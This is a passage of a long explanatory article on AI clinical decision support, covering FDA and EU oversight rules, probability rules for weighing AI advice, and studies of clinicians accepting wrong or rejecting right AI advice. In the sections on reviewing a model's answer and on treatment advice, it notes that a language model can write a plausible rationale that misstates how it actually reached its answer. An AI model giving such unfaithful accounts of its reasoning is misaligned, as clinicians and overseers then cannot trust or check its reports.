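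Another official at the briefing, Danielle Faruq, said the disclosure recommendations had not fundamentally changed. That is true of the data and the study results, which developers should still describe. But a description of the logic or methods, once a required part of the recommended summary, is now an optional example. Under the new text, developers should also put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. This is sensible, since a clinician is unlikely to read a long technical document between patients, but it may leave clinicians less to review.

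The change on automation bias is harder to justify. In 2022 the FDA warned that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information, and used this to explain why such software should be classed as a device. In 2026 it dropped the warning along with the strict policy, but cited no evidence that the risk had fallen. The 2026 version's only reference on automation bias is a 2004 American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference paper on time-critical decision systems.

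### Three products

| Criterion | Guideline-matching tool | Sepsis alert | Language model that proposes one diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Failed if it analyses hourly or continuous readings | Met if it reads only text and individual results |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met if it uses only individual results and notes | Unclear if the developer cannot verify the sources |
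| 3. Recommendation to a professional | Met if it gives options | Failed | Failed, with possible leniency |
| 4. Independent review | Met with enough disclosure | Failed, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what it shows and on urgency |
| Likely result | Exempt | Device | Depends on the use |

The guideline-matching tool is the simplest case. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It cites the guideline, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and reports missing data. A doctor can open the guideline and check whether the tool applied it correctly.

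A similar tool can fail because its developer explains too little. The FDA describes software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It gives a list, and the decision is not urgent, but it is still a device because the doctor cannot learn which parts of the record it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its suggestions.

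The FDA lists a sepsis alert as an example of a device because it supports an urgent decision about a life-threatening condition. An alert based on hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings also fails the first criterion. Deoras said that software with an alarm, or software used in acute care, is not automatically a device if the clinician has time to consider the basis of the advice. Clinicians still review the output of sepsis alerts that are devices, but the FDA does not accept that review as a substitute for its own.

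The language model's regulatory status can depend on the patient. Suppose it takes a written history and some test results and returns "gout". If other diagnoses are highly improbable and the doctor can check the reasoning, the developer may benefit from enforcement discretion. If it returns "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lungs that can kill within hours, the decision is urgent and the model fails the fourth criterion. To stay outside device regulation, the developer would have to limit the product to non-urgent problems and have a reliable way to recognise urgent ones.

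The second criterion may also be a problem. Software fails this criterion if it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. It is unclear whether this requirement covers all of a language model's training data or only the documents the model looks up when it answers.

### Reviewing a language model's answer

When asked in March how the fourth criterion applies to language models, Deoras said that software built on a language model may meet the criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. This answer doesn't rule out any such software, but it mostly restates the criterion.

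Developers have a more specific answer in the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), which argues that independent review does not require access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), source code or training data. A product needs to give enough understandable context, such as the inputs it used, a clinical rationale and links to evidence. This is reasonable up to a point, since a doctor would learn nothing useful from billions of weights.

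But "basis" can mean either the evidence for a recommendation or the process that produced it. A doctor can check the evidence by confirming that the patient has a fever and that the cited guideline exists and applies. A rationale written by a language model may not describe the process accurately, since the model can produce a plausible justification for an answer it reached another way. The evidence matters more when deciding about one patient.

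Good evidence for an answer does not show what the model left out. If the model proposes pneumonia and cites the fever and cough, the doctor can confirm both in seconds. But the doctor has to read the record or examine the patient again to discover that the model missed a swollen leg, which might point to a clot. A full review of an open-ended diagnosis can therefore take about as long as making the diagnosis. Reviewing a guideline match is different because the guideline sets out what to check.

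Another option is to keep the language model out of the clinical decision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A clinician can read a fixed protocol, but the product loses the model's ability to handle cases its designers did not foresee. The Congressional Research Service says no generative AI device appears to have been authorised. Its report may predate the clearance, or may not count such a product as generative AI.

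The FDA assumes in its examples of acceptable software that the professional has "sufficient time and training". Its guidance treats lack of time as a problem of urgent decisions, but a doctor who has to approve forty routine recommendations in a morning has the same problem. A tool could therefore meet the federal criterion even if the doctor's check of its advice would not count as review under Utah's draft law.

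### The FDA's plans for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA's usual approach is to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, the agency accepts that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical.

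Under the paper's proposal, each function's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In FDA examples cited by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive.

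The FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge the output, and it asks about generalists using tools in place of specialists. It also notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency sees its interest in the user's clinical knowledge as consistent with the fourth criterion, which concerns independent review.

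The FDA is considering testing these devices in much the way medicine assesses doctors. Developers would first benchmark skills such as clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and expressing uncertainty. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which could involve past patients' data, actors playing patients or a prospective clinical study. Another option is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a real clinic but its outputs do not affect care. This can measure the software's accuracy, but measuring how clinicians respond to its mistakes requires a study in which they see the output and make decisions.

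The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. Innolitics, which helps developers obtain clearance, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch is expensive and tests one version on one population, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Both points are fair, but patients treated before monitoring finds a fault are exposed to it.

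The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports rating risk on two scales but wants to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, and that formal policy could take several months or years.

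### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the EU, designing a tool for clinician review does not exempt it from regulation. The AI Act makes human oversight an extra duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A guideline-matching tool that uses AI could therefore be exempt in the US and high-risk in the EU.

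Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This requirement is modest, because a clinician can know about automation bias and still follow wrong advice, and the Act sets no limit on how often that may happen.

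Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that names a junior doctor as overseer but expects the doctor to accept every output has not given the doctor the necessary authority. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

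These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products listed in Annex I, which already have their own EU safety laws and include medical devices. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both lists, so its developer would be safer planning for 2027. The rules could change again, since in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly.

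### The US rule on discrimination

Another US rule applies to hospitals and clinics whether or not the FDA regulates the tool. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, organisations have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

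This duty addresses a problem clinicians can rarely detect when reviewing one patient at a time. For example, some older formulas for kidney function adjusted the result for Black patients, which could make their disease look milder and delay referral for a transplant. Each result looked plausible by itself, and the effect was visible only across many patients.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The decision left in place the duty to make reasonable efforts on the other grounds. But the department issued its first rule under section 1557 in 2016 and rewrote it in 2020 and 2024, so a hospital should confirm that section 92.210, which sets out this duty, is still in force before building a review process around it.

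## Weighing one recommendation against one's own judgment

Regulators can require that clinicians be able to check a tool's advice, but clinicians still have to decide what to do when they disagree with it. Either the advice or the clinician could be wrong, and both are usually uncertain. Probability theory has a rule for combining two uncertain opinions, and a rough version is simple enough to use on a ward.

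### The steps for one case

1. Form a view before looking at the output, if possible as a rough probability. A radiologist who sees a faint bright patch on a head scan might put the chance of bleeding at 10%.
2. Check that the tool suits the patient and had the right inputs. A bleed detector that its developer tested only on adults may be unreliable for a child, and a sepsis score means little if a loose sensor supplied the heart rate.
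3. Ask what the output adds. A flag on a patch the radiologist has already examined adds less than a flag on one they overlooked.
4. Combine the output with the first view to get a new probability.
5. Compare that probability with the threshold for action, the point above which acting does more good than harm.
6. Record the decision and the reason, for example "AI flag reviewed, patch unchanged since last year's scan, calcium".

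A clinician who sees the AI's output before forming their own estimate may count it twice, once in that estimate and again when combining the estimate with the output. Some software makes it hard to avoid seeing the output first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a detector for pulmonary embolism that moves flagged scans to the top of the queue and marks them with a bright orange alert. A radiologist using it can still read the scan before opening the tool's preview image, and ask what they would have concluded without the alert.

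If an input was wrong, the clinician should correct it and run the tool again rather than guess how to adjust the output. Recording the reason for an override helps the next doctor and lets the hospital find out later which overrides were right. The record may also matter in court. Few clinicians have time to do calculations for every patient, so the steps are most useful when the output disagrees with the clinician's first view.

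### Combining the two opinions

Suppose the radiologist estimates a 10% chance of bleeding and the tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 100 have bleeding and 900 do not. The tool correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900. Half of the flagged patients have bleeding, so a flag raises the chance from 10% to 50%. Among the 820 patients without a flag, 10 have bleeding, so the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1.2%.

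The general rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a result occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it. For a flag, the ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 9 gives even odds, or a 50% probability. For a negative result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, or 1/9, which gives odds of 1 to 81.

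In the earlier example, a flag from an equally accurate tool meant only a 16% chance of bleeding, because just 2% of all scans show bleeding. Here, a radiologist has already seen something suspicious on the scan, so bleeding was more likely even before the tool flagged it.

However, this arithmetic assumes that the tool is as accurate on this kind of scan as it is overall. It often isn't, because the radiologist and the software examine the same image. A bleed that a radiologist considers only 10% likely is probably small or faint, and software tends to miss such bleeds too, as the Danish tool did. Suppose the tool catches only 60% of the bleeds this radiologist tends to miss, and still wrongly flags 10% of patients without bleeding.

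| | Tool catches 90% of these bleeds | Tool catches 60% of these bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per 1,000 patients | 90 | 60 |
| False flags per 1,000 patients | 90 | 90 |
| Chance of bleeding after a flag | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of bleeding after a negative result | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Shared errors weaken the flag somewhat, but they weaken the negative result more. After a negative result, bleeding is nearly four times as likely as the simple calculation suggests. A negative result is least reassuring for the cases that the clinician is most likely to miss.

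The reader and the tool can also share false alarms. For example, both a trainee and the tool can mistake calcium in the choroid plexus for blood. If the tool also wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless patches that this radiologist found suspicious, a flag would raise the chance of a bleed to only 18%.

Manufacturers usually report accuracy across all patients, so clinicians rarely know these figures. A department could estimate them by running the tool on past cases that its readers missed or found difficult. Until then, clinicians can sensibly treat the published figures as a rough upper limit on how far a result should move their estimate.

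### The threshold for action

Whether 40% is high enough to act on depends on the harm of each mistake. Let A be the harm of acting on a patient who does not have the condition, and N the harm of not acting on a patient who does. If the probability of the condition is p, acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and not acting has an expected harm of p × N. Acting is better when:

p × N > (1 − p) × A

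Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > A ÷ (A + N)

If missing a case and acting unnecessarily are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is 50%. It falls to 10% if missing a case is nine times as harmful, and to about 3% if it is 30 times as harmful. With a 3% threshold, shared errors can change the decision, because a doctor who believed the 1.2% figure would send the patient home, while one who used 4.7% would investigate further.

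How certain a clinician needs to be depends on the action. A repeat scan does little harm, so even a small chance of bleeding justifies it, but brain surgery requires near certainty. An AI flag far too weak to justify surgery can therefore be a good reason to repeat the scan.

The threshold also shows when an output cannot affect the decision. If a doctor puts the chance of a condition at 60% and would treat at anything above 10%, a negative result from the 90% tool would lower the chance only to 14%, and the doctor would still treat. Unless the tool might reveal something else, the doctor can treat without waiting for it.

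### How radiologists combined them in an experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared radiologists' behavior with the correct rule. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so accuracy here means agreement with experts.

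The AI was a research model from 2019 that analysed only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, but on average this did not make them more accurate. Having the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was near zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

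To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the rule in which people can give either opinion the wrong weight:

log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who followed the correct rule would have b = d = 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight (d = 0.88) but gave the AI's only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (b = 0.26). The researchers call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect".

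With those weights, the radiologist in the head-scan example would move from 10% to only about 20% after a flag, and to about 8% after a negative result. This is only an illustration, because the experiment used probabilities for chest findings rather than flags for bleeding. The treatment decisions in the experiment implied that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as harmful as a missed finding, which puts the threshold for acting at one third. A radiologist with that threshold would not act at 20%, even though the correct estimate was 50%, or 40% with shared errors.

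The AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse because they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading. They also underweighted the prediction, but that alone cannot explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a person who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a clear shadow and puts the chance at 80%, and the AI's prediction is 40%. If the AI analysed the same shadow, its lower prediction may be a reason for doubt. If its evidence were independent, 40% would seem to support the radiologist, because it is well above 10%. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where the correct rule would have lowered them.

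Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, hospitals should give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. Correcting the mistakes matters because the study's figures suggest that combining both opinions properly would do better than either one alone. Before the experiment, the radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and seen its output on 50 example cases, so a short introduction like this is evidently not enough. The experiment did not test whether longer training or feedback would work better.

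Some radiologists did benefit, and Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* to find out which ones. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, the better their confidence in their own readings matched that accuracy, the more they improved with AI. The difference was small, about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation of calibration, and it was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses. The finding is still plausible, because a radiologist who is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time will dismiss good advice even if they combine the AI's opinion with their own perfectly.

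### Checking in daily practice

The radiologists in the experiment all used the same interface and AI, but clinicians in a hospital differ in how much time and other evidence they have for checking a result. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on more than 500 hours of observing radiologists at a large US teaching hospital in 2019. The 40 radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool, and formed a view before opening the tool's result. In every department, the result usually differed from that view and came without an explanation.

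Radiologists who looked for lung cancer on CT scans investigated when the tool's results differed from their own. They zoomed in on the marked spot, followed it through neighbouring slices to see whether it was a blood vessel, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. When the tool marked three spots that one radiologist had not expected, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. They regularly used the tool's results, and one delayed a report, hoping a broken connection would be restored.

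The breast radiologists averaged less than three minutes per case and usually dismissed unexpected marks after a quick look. They also gave little weight to negative results. One said that if an area looked worrying, the lack of a mark could not justify skipping a biopsy. The arithmetic often supports this. If a radiologist put the chance of cancer at 30%, a negative result from a tool that caught 60% of such cancers and had a specificity of 90% would lower it only to 16%.

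In the third department, radiologists estimated a child's bone age from a single X-ray and a textbook of standard images at one-year intervals. The tool gave answers such as 11 years 8 months. When the radiologists disagreed with an answer, they could only look at the same pictures again, and they rarely changed their minds.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to investigate a result if the tool reduces their uncertainty, they have enough time, and they have rich images to check it against. The departments differed in all three, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also did not measure whether the lung radiologists' final diagnoses were more accurate. It does show that having clinicians form their own view first, as the procedure above recommends, is not enough to make them consider the AI's.

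Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had far more data but less information about how the radiologists reasoned. They tracked more than 117,000 scans at a US health system that introduced the pulmonary embolism detector between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its flags. Some gap is reasonable, since a tool's flags are usually much more likely to be wrong than its negative results.

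The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to defer to the tool. Either change would raise the agreement rate, so the rate alone can't show which occurred.

The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the mouse pointer over an alert. Those who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while agreement was 81% among both those who hovered less and those who hovered more. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered less were bypassing the tool and those who hovered more were examining its results closely. If so, two doctors with the same override rate can be reviewing AI advice in different ways.

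Clinicians say they check AI advice. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025, and interviewed 11. An emergency physician described the approach as "trust, but verify". A nurse who trusted AI "only 50%" still went through the reasoning and applied it to the patient. Several worried about the data fed into the AI, and the same physician said recorded vital signs contained a great deal of "garbage".

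Three quarters of those surveyed would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. Darla and colleagues interpret this as a belief that sicker patients need more human judgment. That belief is understandable, but clinicians have the least time to verify advice about critically ill patients, when they most want to verify it. Severity of illness is also an imperfect guide to the tool's accuracy, which the hospital would have to measure separately.

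These accounts describe what clinicians intend to do. Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice, the interviews used mock alerts, and several of the researchers were working on a trial of the system the alerts came from.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A later scan or biopsy can often show whether a diagnosis was right. With treatment, clinicians see what happened after the option they chose but not what would have happened after the others. Treatment advice therefore seldom comes with a known sensitivity and specificity, and without these clinicians cannot work out a likelihood ratio.

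Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied this problem with 24 intensive care clinicians and a well-known AI model for treating sepsis. The model recommends how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give each patient. Its developers had derived the recommendations from the outcomes of past patients, but nobody had tested in a clinic whether following them saved lives. The clinicians thought aloud while choosing treatment for four real past cases, three of them with the AI. The researchers chose cases in which the model departed from common practice.

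Clinicians chose the recommended treatment 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation, and 33% of the time when they did not. Seven of the 24 ignored the AI throughout. Three either followed each recommendation completely or rejected it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other 12 negotiated, in the researchers' term, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing a dose, or agreeing with the plan but waiting a couple of hours before starting part of it.

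It is natural to negotiate with advice that seems partly right, but doing so is risky because the model rates fluids and vasopressors as a combination. A clinician who follows its advice on only one of them ends up with a third plan, which is neither the model's recommendation nor the clinician's original choice. The clinician should assess that plan on its own merits instead of assuming that a compromise is safer.

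Eleven of the clinicians said they would settle a disagreement with the model by collecting more information at the bedside. For example, raising a patient's legs sends blood back to the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. An ultrasound scan can also help answer this question. Collecting new information is often the best check available, because the model had no access to these tests and their results are therefore much less likely to repeat its errors.

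The clinicians also checked whether the advice was plausible. One said that 75 mL of fluid over four hours was like "sprinkling water on her". The model had sorted past doses into five groups, which made most of its fluid options far smaller than doctors normally give. Another clinician preferred to give some fluid, look for an effect within an hour or two, and decide again. This limits the harm if the advice is wrong, though a patient who improves might have done so without the fluid.

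Language models add another difficulty, since the same question can get a different answer the next time. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn this into a set of tests for a single recommendation. Suppose a model recommends one antibiotic over another. Their approach would be to:

- ask the same question several times
- swap the order of the two drugs, or reword the question without changing its meaning
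- add a plausible detail, such as poor kidney function
- move to a broader or related case, such as a similar infection elsewhere in the body

If the choice changes when someone repeats or rewords the question, the doctor should give it no weight. But if it changes when someone adds poor kidney function to the case, the change may be correct. The recommendation then depends on the patient's kidney function, so the doctor needs to check it before following the recommendation. A choice that passes all four tests has the broadest support.

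Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 general decisions rather than on patient care. For six of the seven models, people were significantly more likely to agree with one another on questions where the model's recommendation passed more tests. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and a model that learned an outdated guideline could pass every test. The tests are therefore more useful for ruling out advice than for confirming it. A busy doctor could still repeat the question once and vary the fact they are least sure of, and a hospital could automate the other tests for common questions.

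*Critical Engagement* (2025) makes the more demanding proposal that clinicians should see how a model arrived at its advice. It argues that they need this to decide whether to keep or change their own judgment, and that the process can also improve their practice. But a language model's written rationale may not show how it arrived at its advice. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, adding explanations led clinicians to rate the AI as more useful but not to follow it noticeably more often.

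A doctor can check the AI's answer against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs, and ask which reasonable treatments it left out. If doubt remains, they can compare the harm of wrongly following the advice with the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Weak support may be enough for a treatment that is easy to stop, such as a trial of a different blood-pressure tablet, but an irreversible operation calls for an opinion from a second clinician who has not seen the AI's answer.

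## How clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice

In everyday practice, nobody knows at the time which AI advice is wrong, so it is hard to tell a good override from a bad one. Researchers therefore use cases with known answers and often plant errors in the advice. They find that clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice, often in the same study.

### A trial with planted errors

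The most direct test with a language model is a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) and published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. It recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

In one trial, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained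 doctor should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Simple difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

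The adjusted differences come from a statistical model. Such models typically account for other influences on the scores, such as differences between doctors or cases. With only 22 doctors in each group, one group can easily end up with slightly stronger doctors by chance. If the group with flawed advice would otherwise have scored about 2.4 points higher than the other, a gap of 11.6 points means the errors lowered its scores by 14 points.

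Both figures average over all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points, or 28 after adjustment. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation may have been larger.

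However, the gap reflects the benefit of good advice as well as over-reliance on bad advice, because both groups had ChatGPT. Suppose a doctor would score 75% unaided and 85% with good advice. If that doctor spotted and ignored every planted error, they would still score 75% on those cases, 10 points below a colleague with good advice. Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, which probably explains some of it, but they would have needed a third group without AI to say how much.

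In the trial's scoring, the top diagnosis earned up to 18 points, while each of the other correct items earned one. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan the university registered before the trial, gave the top diagnosis at most two points. With the heavier weighting, the main score depends mostly on whether the doctor named the right disease, and less on how well they reasoned.

Planting errors in AI advice is a good way to test cause and effect, because researchers choose at random who sees the wrong advice. It can't show how often wrong advice harms patients, since the researchers also choose the error rate. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones if they fall on cases that doctors also find difficult. But a doctor working from a written case can't examine the patient or order another test, which could make planted errors harder to catch.

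### How consistent the effects are

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. The table lists the effects that several of those studies tested.

| Effect | Studies that found it |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance | 9 of 10 |
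| Prior attitudes predicted how often clinicians accepted advice | 10 of 11 |
| Experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful | 4 of 5 |
| Experts agreed with the AI less often | 5 of 10 |
| AI improved non-experts' performance more than experts' | 6 of 16 (2 found the opposite) |

The effects of wrong advice and prior attitudes are the most consistent across the studies, though "attitudes" covers several things, including trust in AI, confidence in one's own ability and a preference for human advice. Most of the studies concerned diagnosis from images. Only three used language models, and only two took place in real clinical care.

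### Experience and training

The best-known evidence on experience predates the current models. It comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

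| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start had given them a reason to trust the system. The experiment therefore resembles a situation in which a tool works well at first and then deteriorates, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner. Like the Pakistani trial, it compares wrong advice with right advice, so the drop in accuracy partly reflects the loss of useful help.

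*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) better isolates the harm, because nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. The groups were small, but the false marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers.

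Experience does not always make clinicians better at using AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts simply accept less AI advice, right or wrong. This raises both c and r in the accuracy condition, so whether it helps depends on how accurate the experts are compared with the AI.

The evidence for training is weaker. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, so the trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training makes this less likely. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors, also recruited only people with AI training. Among the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it. Two others tested whether knowing more about AI improved decisions, and one found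 no effect while the other found worse performance. Qazi's group has since tested a prompt for doctors to think again, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Accepting advice despite doubts

Most of these studies involved doctors, though nurses also use decision support. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 68 people through an online survey panel, of whom 59 said they were registered nurses and 9 said they were physicians. Each saw 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been right. They gained 10 points for a good decision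 and lost 10 for a bad one.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (half) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (about 16%). The rejections include 26 cases in which a participant recorded no answer within the 45-second limit. Without those, the rejection rate is 13%.

The participants made the correct decision about 66% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 48% and rejecting every one 52%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They also trusted wrong recommendations less, rating them about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them. A hospital that only surveyed its nurses about trust might conclude from the lower ratings that the nurses were catching the errors.

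The lower trust is an average, so the results do not show that individual participants recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The study also did not set out to test whether nurses can diagnose patients independently. In the study, a nurse who would normally pass a puzzling case to a doctor had only two options, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how often nurses on a ward would follow wrong advice.

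### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians can lose more by ignoring right advice than by accepting wrong advice, although wrong advice gets more attention. In the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues, for example, doctors gained little from a model that diagnosed better than they did.

A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), counted both kinds of mistake. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it uses. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 of their answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

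| Situation | Decisions | Good outcome | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 171 | Adopted the right answer: 110 | 61 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 48 | Kept the right answer: 31 | 17 |

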